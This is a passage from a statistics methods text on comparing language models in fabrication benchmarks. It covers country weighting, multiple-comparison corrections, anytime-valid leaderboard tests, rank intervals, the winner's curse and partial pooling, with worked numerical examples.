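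If the gap between two models were the same in every country, the choice of weights would not affect which model came first. When the gap varies, the order can change. In Alrajeh's comparison, giving the two laws equal weight puts GPT-OSS ahead. Weighting them by the number of people they cover, about 450 million in the EU and 35 million in Saudi Arabia, puts Nemotron ahead by the same margin:

| Weighting | Weight of EU law | Nemotron | GPT-OSS |
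|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 27.5% | 23.0% |
| By population | 93% | 5.7% | 10.2% |

The models tie when the EU law has a weight of about 71%. Each model gave only about 80 responses per law, so neither model's lead on a single law is statistically significant. The example therefore does not establish which model is better under either weighting.

Equal weights suit a claim about how models perform across countries, and population weights suit a claim about how they perform on the country where a typical person lives. To estimate how often users will see fabrications, the best weight for each country is the share of users' real questions that are about it, but researchers outside the AI companies rarely have those data.

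Weighting countries by population makes the result much less precise, because India and China together have more than a third of the world's people. The number of equally weighted countries that would give the same precision is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For all 195 countries weighted by population, that number is about 14.

The weighting of countries affects the error even if the benchmark covers every country. With 20 prompts per country and a within-country variance of 0.17, the minimum detectable difference is 1.8 points with equal weights and about 6.8 points with population weights. Asking more prompts about the largest countries would recover most of the lost precision. It is therefore best to choose the main weighting before designing the benchmark, which also prevents a researcher from picking the weights that favour a particular model. Reporting the results under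 a second weighting shows whether the models' ranking depends on the choice of weights.

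## Correcting significance tests when many models are compared

A benchmark of 20 models allows 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairwise comparisons. If all 20 models had the same true fabrication rate, tests at the 5% level would find a significant difference in 9.5 of those pairs on average. Multiple-comparison corrections limit such false positives by requiring stronger evidence for each pair. The researcher then needs more prompts or has to accept a lower chance of detecting real differences.

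### How false positives accumulate

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. If m tests at the 5% level were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95^m. That gives 26.5% for the six pairs among four models, and more than 99.99% for 190 pairs.

Pairwise tests are not independent, because each model appears in several pairs. If model A does unusually well on the chosen prompts by chance, its fabrication rate will look too low next to B's, C's and D's, which can cause several false positives at once. The average number of false positives per benchmark is the same as for independent tests, but they are concentrated in fewer benchmarks.

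Mandujano Reyes simulated 2,000 benchmarks in which four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19.2% of them, well below the 26.5% expected if the six tests were independent. Mandujano Reyes attributes the difference to the correlation between the models' results on shared questions, but it can arise simply because some pairs share a model. If all the models' results are equally variable and equally correlated, the gap between A and B has a correlation of 0.5 with the gap between A and C, even if each model answers its own set of prompts. The theoretical rate for four such models is 20.3%, which is within the simulation's margin of error. For 20 models it is 92%, so at least one false positive is still very likely, even though the independence formula overstates the rate.

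### Choosing the family of comparisons

A correction depends on the family of comparisons, the set of tests over which the researcher wants to control false positives. Testing all pairs of 20 models suits a study that might discuss any difference in the table. Testing only neighbours in the ranking takes 19 comparisons, and so does testing each model against one reference model, such as the one an organization already uses.

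The researcher has to choose the family of tests before seeing the results. Suppose 20 models are equally good, and a researcher looks at the scores and tests only the best against the worst. That pair has the largest of 190 gaps, so the chance of a false positive is 92%, the same as for testing every pair.

Which models are adjacent in the ranking also depends on the results, but a researcher can commit in advance to testing whichever pairs turn out to be adjacent. Kotawala does this, defining one family of tests for adjacent ranks and another for all pairs before looking at any p-values. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about a software library for comparing models, is stricter. Its example discusses only the eight adjacent gaps among nine models but corrects for all 36 pairs, because the software tested them all.

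The family of tests grows quickly when a study breaks its results down. Comparing every pair of Hung's four models on each of 18 indicators would take 108 tests. Arawjo gives the example of eight models with five prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs to compare. A researcher can keep the main family small by naming the comparisons that matter most and labelling the rest as exploratory.

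### Bonferroni and the cost in prompts

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 190 pairs, a difference is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/190, or 0.00026. This keeps the probability of at least one false positive at or below 0.05, because that probability can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the individual tests, however the tests are correlated.

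For 190 pairs, the stricter threshold replaces the 1.96 in the sample-size formula with 3.65, so the required sample grows by a factor of (3.65 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)², or about 2.6. The last column of the table applies this increase to fabrication rates of 20% and 25% with a correlation of 0.5 between models.

| Models | Pairs | p-value threshold | Standard errors needed | Sample multiplier | Prompts per model |
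|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 550 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0083 | 2.64 | 1.54 | 840 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.0033 | 2.94 | 1.82 | 990 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0011 | 3.26 | 2.14 | 1,170 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.00026 | 3.65 | 2.57 | 1,410 |
| 58 | 1,653 | 0.00003 | 4.17 | 3.20 | 1,750 |

The first few added comparisons increase the required number of prompts the most. Going from one pair to six raises it by 54%, while going from 190 pairs to 1,653 raises it by only 25%. Comparing 20 models with a single reference takes about 1,030 prompts, roughly a quarter fewer than comparing all pairs.

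The correction greatly reduces the power of a benchmark that is too small. With 550 prompts, a single test detects the five-point gap 80% of the time, but a test corrected for 190 pairs detects it only about 20% of the time.

Hung's benchmark is large enough that the correction makes no difference to the order of its four models. By the most cautious estimate so far, Mistral Large 3's lead over DeepSeek-V3-0324 is 3.9 standard errors. After correcting for the six pairs, a difference must reach 2.64 standard errors to be significant, and correcting for 190 pairs would raise that threshold only to 3.65.

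### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg, with an example

Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate but finds at least as many differences as Bonferroni. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The thresholds rise because the correction no longer needs to cover pairs already found to differ.

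The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. The researcher sorts the p-values from all m comparisons from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on up to 0.05. The last p-value that is within its limit marks the cutoff, and the researcher declares the differences for that pair of models and every pair before it significant.

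Suppose four models have fabrication rates of 20.0%, 21.2%, 25.2% and 25.8%, and the difference between any two rates has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The table gives the significance threshold for each p-value and marks the significant results.

| Pair | Gap | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 5.8 points | 0.0037 | 0.0083 (yes) | 0.0083 (yes) | 0.0083 (yes) |
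| A and C | 5.2 points | 0.0093 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 (yes) | 0.0167 (yes) |
| B and D | 4.6 points | 0.0214 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 (yes) |
| B and C | 4.0 points | 0.0455 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| A and B | 1.2 points | 0.549 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| C and D | 0.6 points | 0.764 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Four pairs are significant without correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. If the p-value for the pair A and C had been 0.018, just over its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, that pair would still have counted as significant because the pair B and D, further down the list, is within its own limit.

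Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by ruling out combinations of equal pairs that are logically impossible. If A and D truly differ, neither B nor C can equal both of them, so at most three of the other five pairs can have a true gap of zero. The limit for the second p-value is therefore 0.05/3 instead of 0.05/5. Here Shaffer's method finds the same two differences as Holm's, but it can find more in other cases.

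Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer are valid however the tests are correlated. The proof for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some forms of positive correlation, and comparisons between all pairs of models do not clearly meet its conditions. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) give a stricter version that is valid for any correlation, but it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 190 pairs that sum is 5.8, which removes much of Benjamini–Hochberg's advantage.

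### Methods that use the correlation between tests

Bonferroni guards against the worst possible correlation between tests, so it is stricter than necessary when pairs share models. The max-T method estimates the right threshold from the data. For a benchmark of facts, it works as follows:

1. For each pair of models, the researcher subtracts the observed gap from the difference on every fact, so that the average difference is zero.
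2. The researcher draws a new set of facts at random from the original ones, allowing repeats and keeping all the models' results for a fact together. If results are clustered by country, the researcher draws whole countries instead.
3. For each pair, the researcher divides the gap in the new set by its standard error, and records the largest result across all pairs.
4. After several thousand repetitions, the threshold is the value that only 5% of the recorded results exceed.

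The Romano–Wolf method adds Holm's idea of testing in steps. After finding the significant pairs, it repeats the calculation for the remaining ones, which usually gives a lower threshold. The Westfall–Young method is similar but shuffles the models' results within each fact.

Tukey's test calculates its threshold from theory instead of resampling, using the distribution of the difference between the highest and lowest of several averages when all the true values are equal. For four models, a gap must exceed 2.57 standard errors, compared with 2.64 for Bonferroni. For 20 models, the thresholds are 3.54 and 3.65. The max-T threshold would be about the same as Tukey's if all the models' results were equally variable and equally correlated. Accounting for the models that comparisons have in common therefore reduces the number of prompts needed in a benchmark of 20 models by only about 5%. The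 reduction is larger if some of the models are near-copies of each other, since comparing a third model with each of them is almost the same test.

Mandujano Reyes recommends an overall test before comparing models in pairs. A repeated-measures analysis of variance compares the variation between the models' average scores with the variation left after removing each question's difficulty. In the simulation, it had a false-positive rate of 5.2%. On the six small models tested on MMLU-Pro, it gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 when the analysis ignored which question each score came from. The Friedman test, a rank-based version that suits yes-or-no scores better, also gave 0.0005.

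A significant overall test shows only that the models are not all equal, so it does not justify uncorrected pairwise tests afterwards. If 19 models are equally good and one is much worse, the overall test will almost certainly be significant. Uncorrected pairwise tests among the 19 equal models will then produce at least one false positive about 90% of the time. Tukey's test controls the family-wise error rate with or without the overall test.

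Tukey's guarantee is exact only if every model answers every question and the errors are independent and equally variable. For mixed-effects models and clustered data, Mandujano Reyes treats it as approximate and suggests Holm or Bonferroni when a researcher needs a firm guarantee.

### Which correction performs best

Arawjo compared ten corrections, plus no correction, in simulations with 3 to 20 models and 15 to 1,000 questions. The table gives results for eight of them on yes-or-no scores. Power here is the chance of finding a significant difference between the best model and every other model.

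| Method | Family-wise error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| max-T | 3.5% | 21.9% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

The methods designed to control the family-wise error rate differ in power by less than two percentage points, except for Friedman–Nemenyi. That test, which older machine-learning studies often used, ranks the models on each question. It probably does badly here because yes-or-no scores produce many ties.

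Benjamini–Hochberg has the highest power because it provides a weaker guarantee. Its low family-wise error rate in the table is consistent with this, because when no models differ, every significant result is false, and controlling the false discovery rate also controls the family-wise rate. When some models do differ, the method no longer guarantees control of the family-wise rate.

Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for benchmarks with at least 30 questions and Shaffer for smaller ones. Romano–Wolf's family-wise error rate rose to 7.8% with only 10 questions from real benchmarks. Shaffer is also safer if any model has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. A model that fabricates 2% of the time needs about 250 prompts to produce five fabrications, so this exception matters for benchmarks of reliable models. Shaffer and Holm also work with p-values from any valid test, including one that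 accounts for clustering by country.

Confidence intervals also need a correction if readers will compare many of them. For up to 100 questions, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. With 190 pairs, it widens a standard interval from 1.96 to 3.64 standard errors on each side of the gap. The max-T intervals were riskier, since in the worst scenario with yes-or-no scores they contained all the true gaps in only 3% of simulations instead of the intended 95%.

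None of these methods corrects for a judge that raises more false alarms about one model than another.

### How corrections changed published comparisons

Corrections mostly affect pairs of models with similar scores. When Kotawala applied Bonferroni to the 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the required sample sizes grew by a factor of 2.11, and the number of pairs with too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size rose from 11 to 14. Two of the three additional pairs had gaps of 2 to 5 points, and the third had a gap of 5 to 15. All six pairs with gaps above 15 points still had enough questions.

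Among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala counts four of the nine adjacent pairs as unresolved, both before and after correcting for nine comparisons. Kotawala adds that these four stay unresolved if the correction covers all 45 pairs, but overlooks that the models ranked fifth and sixth then become unresolved too. That pair would need about 12,400 questions instead of 5,787, slightly more than the 12,032 available. The difference between the two models is still significant after this correction, with a p-value of about 0.003 (0.00006 multiplied by 45).

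Mandujano Reyes compared six models with accuracies between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without correction, and three did with either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. Only two of those three were significant in the mixed-effects model, where the third pair had a p-value of 0.0034 and the threshold was 0.0033. We can learn almost nothing about the models from such a small difference in p-values, so it is better to report the accuracy gap and its confidence interval than only whether the gap was significant.

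Mandujano Reyes describes the two differences that lost significance after correction as indistinguishable from noise. That is too strong, since 15 tests at the 5% level produce at most 0.75 false positives on average. At least one of the two differences may well be real, and a larger sample could settle the question.

Using the same prompts for every model can matter more than the choice of correction. Chandrahas reanalyzed published MMLU scores for nine models, from Llama 3 8B at 69.4% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9%. After Holm's correction for 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant by the usual formula if tested alone. Only the models' overall scores were public, so Chandrahas treated them as if each model had answered separate questions. If the models' results had a correlation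 of 0.3, all three gaps would be significant in a paired test, even after correction. Chandrahas acknowledges that three is therefore an upper limit on the number of adjacent gaps that are not significant.

Several adjusted p-values in this example are identical. Software usually reports Holm's method by multiplying each p-value, from smallest to largest, by the number of pairs remaining, then raising any result that is lower than the previous one to match it. The three non-significant gaps therefore all have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The other five all have 0.0036, which is 36 times 1/10,000 and appears to be the smallest adjusted value the resampling could produce. A study with 190 pairs needs far more than 10,000 resamples, because with 10,000 even the smallest possible p-value would become 0.019 after a Bonferroni correction.

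Pairing made a clearer difference in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which scored 79 models for both imagination and hallucination on 80 prompts. The study compared imagination scores for all 1,653 pairs of the 58 models with complete data and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Paired tests found significant differences between 54 pairs of models, while unpaired tests found none. Differences between prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variance in scores and differences between models for only 0.41%, so the unpaired tests could not detect the differences between models against the much larger variation between prompts.

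Even the paired tests found a significant difference in only 3.3% of the pairs. They did not compare fabrication rates, but a fabrication benchmark of the same size would have a similar problem. With 80 prompts, rates near 20% to 25% and a correlation of 0.5, the minimum detectable difference is 13 points for a single pair and 23 points after a Bonferroni correction for 1,653 pairs. A benchmark of 80 prompts is too small to rank 58 models, whichever correction the researcher uses.

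### When to control each error rate

Controlling the family-wise error rate makes sense when a single false claim would be very harmful, such as when a government agency rules out a supplier based on a claim that its model fabricates more than a competitor's. It also suits claims that depend on several comparisons. For example, the claim that one model is better than all 19 others is true only if all 19 differences are real.

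Controlling the false discovery rate is better for screening. A researcher choosing which of 1,653 pairs to study further can tolerate a few false positives, especially if a second set of prompts will test them. In the study by Tang and colleagues, a pair needed a p-value below about 0.0016 to count as significant, compared with 0.00003 under Bonferroni. About 5% of the 54 differences they found, or two or three pairs, could be false.

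The Benjamini–Hochberg correction offers little protection against false positives among close pairs when most of the other gaps are large. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) compared nine recent models on 160 accounting tasks, with scores from 24.4% to 56.4%. After the correction, 34 of the 36 pairwise differences were significant. The exceptions were the gaps of 1.2 points between Muse-Spark-1.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol and 1.9 points between GLM-5.2 and Grok-4.5.

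Because so many gaps in the family were large, the limit for the 34th p-value was 0.047, almost the same as with no correction. Three of the significant gaps passed only narrowly. Each was just under 4 points and between neighbouring models. Their published adjusted values imply p-values of at least 0.009, while Bonferroni would have required 0.0014. At least five of the eight gaps between neighbouring models would therefore not have been significant under Bonferroni. The three narrow results are even less certain because the tests treat the tasks as independent, although they come from ten simulated companies with 16 tasks each.

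When the false discovery rate is set at 5% for the whole table, the rate among close calls can be much higher. Five percent of the 34 significant differences is 1.7, and any false positives would almost certainly be among the six significant gaps between neighbours. In the worst case, more than a quarter of those six would be false. If readers care mainly about neighbouring ranks, the researcher should correct those comparisons as a separate family. Otherwise, adding a few very weak models to the benchmark would make it easier for close pairs at the top to reach significance.

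The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more useful for secondary questions where few large effects are likely. Benchek and colleagues also tested whether putting specialized accounting software around eight models changed their scores on two measures. Four of the 16 differences had 95% intervals that excluded zero, but only one, a 7.5-point gain for Grok-4.5, was significant after the correction.

### Whether multilevel models make correction unnecessary

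Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, argue that researchers should adjust the estimates instead of the significance threshold. A Bonferroni correction widens the confidence interval around each estimated difference but leaves the estimate unchanged. They recommend multilevel models, which treat the true values as draws from a common distribution and pull the estimates toward each other (partial pooling). The pooling is stronger when the estimates are noisy or the true values seem to differ little, which is when false positives are most likely.

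They also question the goal of avoiding false positives. Two language models almost never have exactly the same fabrication rate, so a claim that they differ is rarely false. It is more useful to avoid naming the wrong model as better or greatly overstating the difference, and partial pooling reduces both risks.

To apply partial pooling to the four models in the worked example, we assume that each rate has an independent standard error of 1.41 points, which gives the gaps their standard error of 2. The variance of the four observed rates is 8.3, and sampling error explains about 2 of that, leaving 6.3 for true differences between the models. Partial pooling multiplies each gap by 6.3/8.3, or 0.76. The gap between A and D shrinks from 5.8 points to 4.4, and its standard error from 2 points to 1.7. The 95% intervals exclude zero for the same three pairs that Benjamini–Hochberg found significant.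 If the four observed rates had differed by no more than sampling error would explain, the gaps would have shrunk almost to zero.

The method needs enough models to estimate how much they truly differ. Four are too few, and the calculation above ignores the resulting uncertainty. The models on a leaderboard also may not resemble draws from a single bell curve. They might include six versions from one developer and one very weak outlier, which would increase the estimated spread, so the method would pull the other models' estimates together less. If its assumptions fail, a multilevel model gives no guarantee about how often its claims will be wrong, whereas Holm's correction keeps its guarantee as long as the individual p-values are valid.

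Significance tests still need correction when they use the mixed models described earlier for countries and facts. These mixed models pool countries and facts, but they treat each language model as a fixed effect and so do not pool the differences between language models. Mandujano Reyes therefore applies a correction after fitting a mixed model of this kind.

Partial pooling is a good way to estimate the gaps between models in a large table, and it avoids overstating the lead of whichever model happens to come first. For a few comparisons with consequences for particular developers, a correction such as Holm is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how the other models' rates are distributed.

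### Leaderboards that keep adding prompts or models

The corrections so far assume that the researcher analyzes the results once. Many leaderboards add prompts over time and update their rankings after each batch. If two models have the same true fabrication rate and a researcher tests the difference after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%, not 5%, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

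An anytime-valid test allows a researcher to check the results as often as they like and stop whenever they choose. In Kotawala's version, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets at even odds on each discordant prompt, where only one of the two models fabricates. If the models are equally good, each bet is a coin toss, and no strategy makes a profit on average. The chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the researcher can declare a difference as soon as the gambler reaches that amount.

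In Kotawala's test, the gambler splits the dollar equally among 98 strategies, each based on a different probability that model B is the one that fabricated. The gambler therefore doesn't need to know in advance how large the difference is.

In the earlier example with 550 prompts, model B alone fabricated on 62 prompts and model A alone on 35. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.006, but the gambler would have only about $5.60, so the anytime-valid test would not yet find a difference. If the split stayed the same, the gambler would reach $20 after about 135 discordant prompts, or 765 prompts in total.

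In Kotawala's simulations, the anytime-valid test needed on average 1.8 to 2.3 times as many questions as a fixed-sample test. For rates of 20% and 25% with a correlation of 0.5, that means roughly 1,000 to 1,300 prompts instead of 550. The false-positive rates were 3.5% and 4.3%. On real leaderboard data, the stricter requirement left 14 of the 40 Open LLM Leaderboard pairs unresolved instead of 11, and five of the nine MMLU-Pro pairs instead of four.

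The test assumes that discordant prompts are independent, which fails if a batch contains many prompts about the same country or several wordings of the same fact. A researcher who expects only two or three updates can instead divide the 5% between them, which is simpler and requires fewer extra prompts than allowing for unlimited checks.

Kotawala presents anytime-valid testing as a response to leaderboards where each new model brings new comparisons, but the test only controls false positives from repeatedly checking a single pair. Adding a 21st model increases the number of pairs from 190 to 210, and the family-wise error rate rises unless the researcher also corrects for the added pairs. With a Bonferroni correction, the gambler for each pair would have to reach $3,800 instead of $20 when there are 190 pairs, and $4,200 when there are 210. If a leaderboard's maintainers recalculate the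 threshold after each addition, they may have to withdraw differences they have already announced.

One way to avoid this is to divide the 5% among future models in advance. The first new model could get 1/(1 × 2) of it, the second 1/(2 × 3), the third 1/(3 × 4), and so on, a series that adds up to one. The family-wise error rate then stays below 5% however many models arrive, but the tests for later models become very strict. The tenth gets a total of 0.05/110, or 0.00045, for all its comparisons.

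Online false-discovery control is less strict with later models because each significant result increases the budget for future tests. A leaderboard using alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, might start with a budget of 0.0475. A test at the 1% level lowers the budget by about 0.01 if it finds nothing and raises it by up to 0.05 if it finds a difference. The budget lasts indefinitely if new models often differ from old ones, but it shrinks and the tests become stricter if they rarely do.

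The standard guarantees for such methods hold only under certain limits on how the tests depend on each other, and comparisons that share models and prompts may not meet those conditions. The order of the tests also affects the results, so the leaderboard's maintainers have to set it by a rule such as release date. For most fabrication benchmarks, it is simpler to publish dated editions, each with a fixed set of models and prompts, and to apply Holm or Romano–Wolf within each edition. Between editions, the maintainers can compare each new model with one reference model chosen in advance, so that each new model adds one test instead of one for every model already listed.

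## Rankings of models and results for single countries

Corrected pairwise tests show which models differ, but not how certain each model's rank is, because a rank depends on comparisons with all the other models at once. In the accounting benchmark by Benchek and colleagues, for example, 34 of 36 differences were significant, but readers still have to work out how certain the third-place model's rank is. Ranks are even less certain for a single country, where each model may have answered only a few prompts.

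### From pairwise intervals to a range of ranks

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, give a method for finding the ranks that a model could plausibly have:

1. The researcher calculates a confidence interval for the gap between every pair of models. The intervals must be wide enough that they all contain the true gaps at once with 95% probability.
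2. For each model, the researcher counts how many others are clearly better and how many are clearly worse, meaning that the interval for the gap excludes zero.
3. The model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of clearly better models. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number of clearly worse ones.

If all the intervals contain the true gaps, all the ranges contain the true ranks, so the ranges need no further correction.

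Suppose we add a fifth model, E, with a fabrication rate of 33.0%, to the four models from the earlier example of Holm's method. The standard error of each gap is still 2 points. With ten pairs, a Bonferroni interval extends 2.81 standard errors on either side of the gap, so one model is clearly better than another if their gap is more than 5.6 points.

| Model | Fabrication rate | Clearly better models | Clearly worse models | Range of ranks |
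|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% | none | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| B | 21.2% | none | E | 1 to 4 |
| C | 25.2% | none | E | 1 to 4 |
| D | 25.8% | A | E | 2 to 4 |
| E | 33.0% | A, B, C, D | none | 5 |

Only E has a certain rank, and A, B or C could be the best model.

If the researcher had planned to ask only about model A, just four comparisons would matter. The threshold would fall to 5.0 points, C would also be clearly worse than A, and A's range would narrow to 1–2. But the narrower range is not valid if the researcher chose A because it came first. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) recommends ranges that hold for all models at once when someone will select a model after seeing the ranking.

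A common shortcut is to resample the prompts many times, rank the models each time and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Mogstad and colleagues show that this bootstrap method fails when several models are tied, because each resample is drawn from the observed data and so carries over chance differences as if they were real. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports simulations with ties in which the bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges based on pairwise tests.

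In the accounting benchmark, counting the significant differences places Muse-Spark-1.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol at rank 2 or 3, GLM-5.2 and Grok-4.5 at rank 5 or 6, and each of the other five models at a single rank. These ranges are too narrow for a 95% guarantee because the tests controlled only the false discovery rate. With a Bonferroni correction, at least six of the nine models would have an uncertain rank. The four models in Hung's benchmark are far enough apart that each has only one possible rank.

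### Groups of tied models

In the table, A and D differ significantly, but B does not differ significantly from either. These results are consistent because a non-significant difference means that the data do not show which model is better. The data can be enough to rank A and D against each other but not enough to rank B against either.

Tied models therefore often form overlapping groups. Here A, B and C are one group, B, C and D are another, and E is on its own. A leaderboard that puts each model in only one group cannot show all of these ties. If it puts C and D in separate groups, readers will assume that C is better than D, although the two are only 0.6 points apart.

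*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) sorts models into tiers that have this problem. A model is in tier 1 if no other model is clearly better than it. Otherwise, it is one tier below the lowest-placed model that is clearly better than it. This puts A, B and C in tier 1, D in tier 2 and E in tier 3, even though only A is clearly better than D. Khosravi and Huo warn that being in a higher tier does not prove that a model is better than one in a lower tier. A model with very few results would also be in tier 1, because no model would yet be clearly better than it. Publishing the range of ranks for each model is safer.

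### How certain ranks are on real leaderboards

Mogstad and colleagues found that the ranks of countries in PISA, an international school test, were fairly certain, especially at the top and bottom, but that the ranks of US neighbourhoods by children's chances of moving up the income ladder were not. A housing programme in the Seattle area had encouraged families to move to neighbourhoods in the top third, but according to a 2022 brief from the Becker Friedman Institute, all but two of the 397 neighbourhoods could have belonged there. Long lists of small units are hard to rank because they involve many comparisons and little data on each unit.

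Language-model leaderboards vary in the same way. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed 45 models from Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, in first place, had a single possible rank. The model in second place could have been anywhere from second to seventh, and the one in eleventh place anywhere from ninth to twentieth. The 95% confidence level applies to each model's range separately, so ranges that held for all 45 models at once would be wider.

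The unit of analysis can matter more than the number of responses. In their other paper, Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each question. Treating all 570,000 answers per model as independent gave each model a single rank instead of a range. When they treated the subjects as the sample, which is necessary for conclusions about new subjects, the models' ranges of possible ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. In a worldwide fabrication benchmark, countries correspond to the subjects.

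They also found that 27 of the 57 subjects barely separated the models, and suggested leaving such subjects out to make the ranking clearer. For a claim about the whole world, leaving out the countries where all models do equally well would be a mistake, because it would make the average gap between models look larger than it is.

Khosravi and Huo designed their ranges for leaderboards that people check while results are still arriving. In a simulation with six equally good models and 200 checks, standard ranges were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for theirs. They also applied their method to the 20 best of 395 models. It confirmed 50% of the true pairwise orderings halfway through MMLU and 99% by the end. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the figures were 17% and 82%. The "true" ordering is the one on the full set of questions,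 so the final percentages would be lower for claims about new questions.

Three other 2026 papers use the same counting step. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* lets the ranks depend on the prompt, *Low Rank for Rank* gives separate ranks for each task, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* uses human judgments to help rank models.

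### Why the top model's score is too good

The model with the lowest observed fabrication rate usually owes its position partly to a low true rate and partly to chance. Its observed rate is therefore lower than its true rate on average, an effect known as the winner's curse.

If 20 models all have a true fabrication rate of 20% and answer the same 500 prompts, each observed rate has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the correlation between the models' results is 0.5, half of the variance is common to all the models, because an easy set of prompts lowers every rate. The other half is specific to each model and has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the top-ranked model's observed rate will be about 2.4 points too low on average, at 17.6%.

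The bias is smaller when the models really differ, because luck then has less influence on which one ranks first. The table shows the average bias for 500 prompts.

| Models | Bias if all are equally good | Bias if true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 2.4 points | 0.9 points |
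| 50 | 2.8 points | 1.1 points |

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh prompts. Luck on the first set doesn't affect the second, so the new rate is correct on average. A researcher with 1,000 prompts could choose the winner on 500 and report its rate on the other 500, though the standard error would be about 1.4 times as large as with all 1,000. The two sets should cover different facts, not just different wordings of the same facts.

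Partial pooling corrects the bias in the top-ranked model's measured rate without new prompts, by moving every model's rate toward the mean. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and the sampling variance is 1.6, it multiplies each model's distance from the mean by 9/(9 + 1.6), or 0.85. Among 20 models, the lowest measured rate would on average be 6.1 points below the mean. Pooling reduces that distance to 5.2 points, which removes the bias of 0.9 points. With only a few models, retesting on new prompts is more reliable.

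### Fabrication rates for single countries

Testing 20 models on 100 countries gives 2,000 fabrication rates. If each rate comes from 20 prompts, a model that fabricates on four of them has an observed rate of 20% and a 95% Wilson interval of 8% to 42%. Arawjo recommends this interval for a single rate with 15 to 100 prompts and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100.

With so many rates, some will look extreme by chance. If all 2,000 true rates were 20%, about 20 of the observed rates would be 45% or higher and about 23 would be zero. So a headline about the country where a model fabricates most would be subject to the same selection effect as the top of a leaderboard.

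Comparing two models within a country is just as difficult. With 20 prompts, fabrication rates near 20% and 25%, and a correlation of 0.5, the minimum detectable difference is about 26 points, and correcting for the 19,000 possible comparisons would raise it.

### Partial pooling, with one country worked through

Partial pooling improves the estimate for each country by using the results for the others:

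pooled rate = average rate + w × (country's rate − average rate)

w = true variance between countries / (true variance between countries + sampling variance)

The weight w is close to 1 when countries differ a lot or have many prompts, and close to 0 when most of the observed variation is noise. Suppose one model has an average rate of 20% across 100 countries, with 20 prompts in each:

1. The observed country rates have a standard deviation of 11.9 points, or a variance of 0.0141.
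2. The researcher estimates the sampling variance by calculating rate × (1 − rate)/19 for each country and averaging the results. Here it is 0.0077.
3. Subtracting leaves 0.0064 for true differences, which is a standard deviation of 8 points.
4. The weight is 0.0064/0.0141, or 0.45.
5. In one country, the model fabricated on 9 of 20 prompts, or 45%. The pooled rate is 20% + 0.45 × 25 points, or about 31%.

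The calculation is equivalent to adding 24 imaginary prompts with a 20% fabrication rate to the country's 20 real ones. Under a standard model for such rates (the beta-binomial), the 95% interval is about 19% to 46%, compared with 26% to 66% from the country's own prompts alone.

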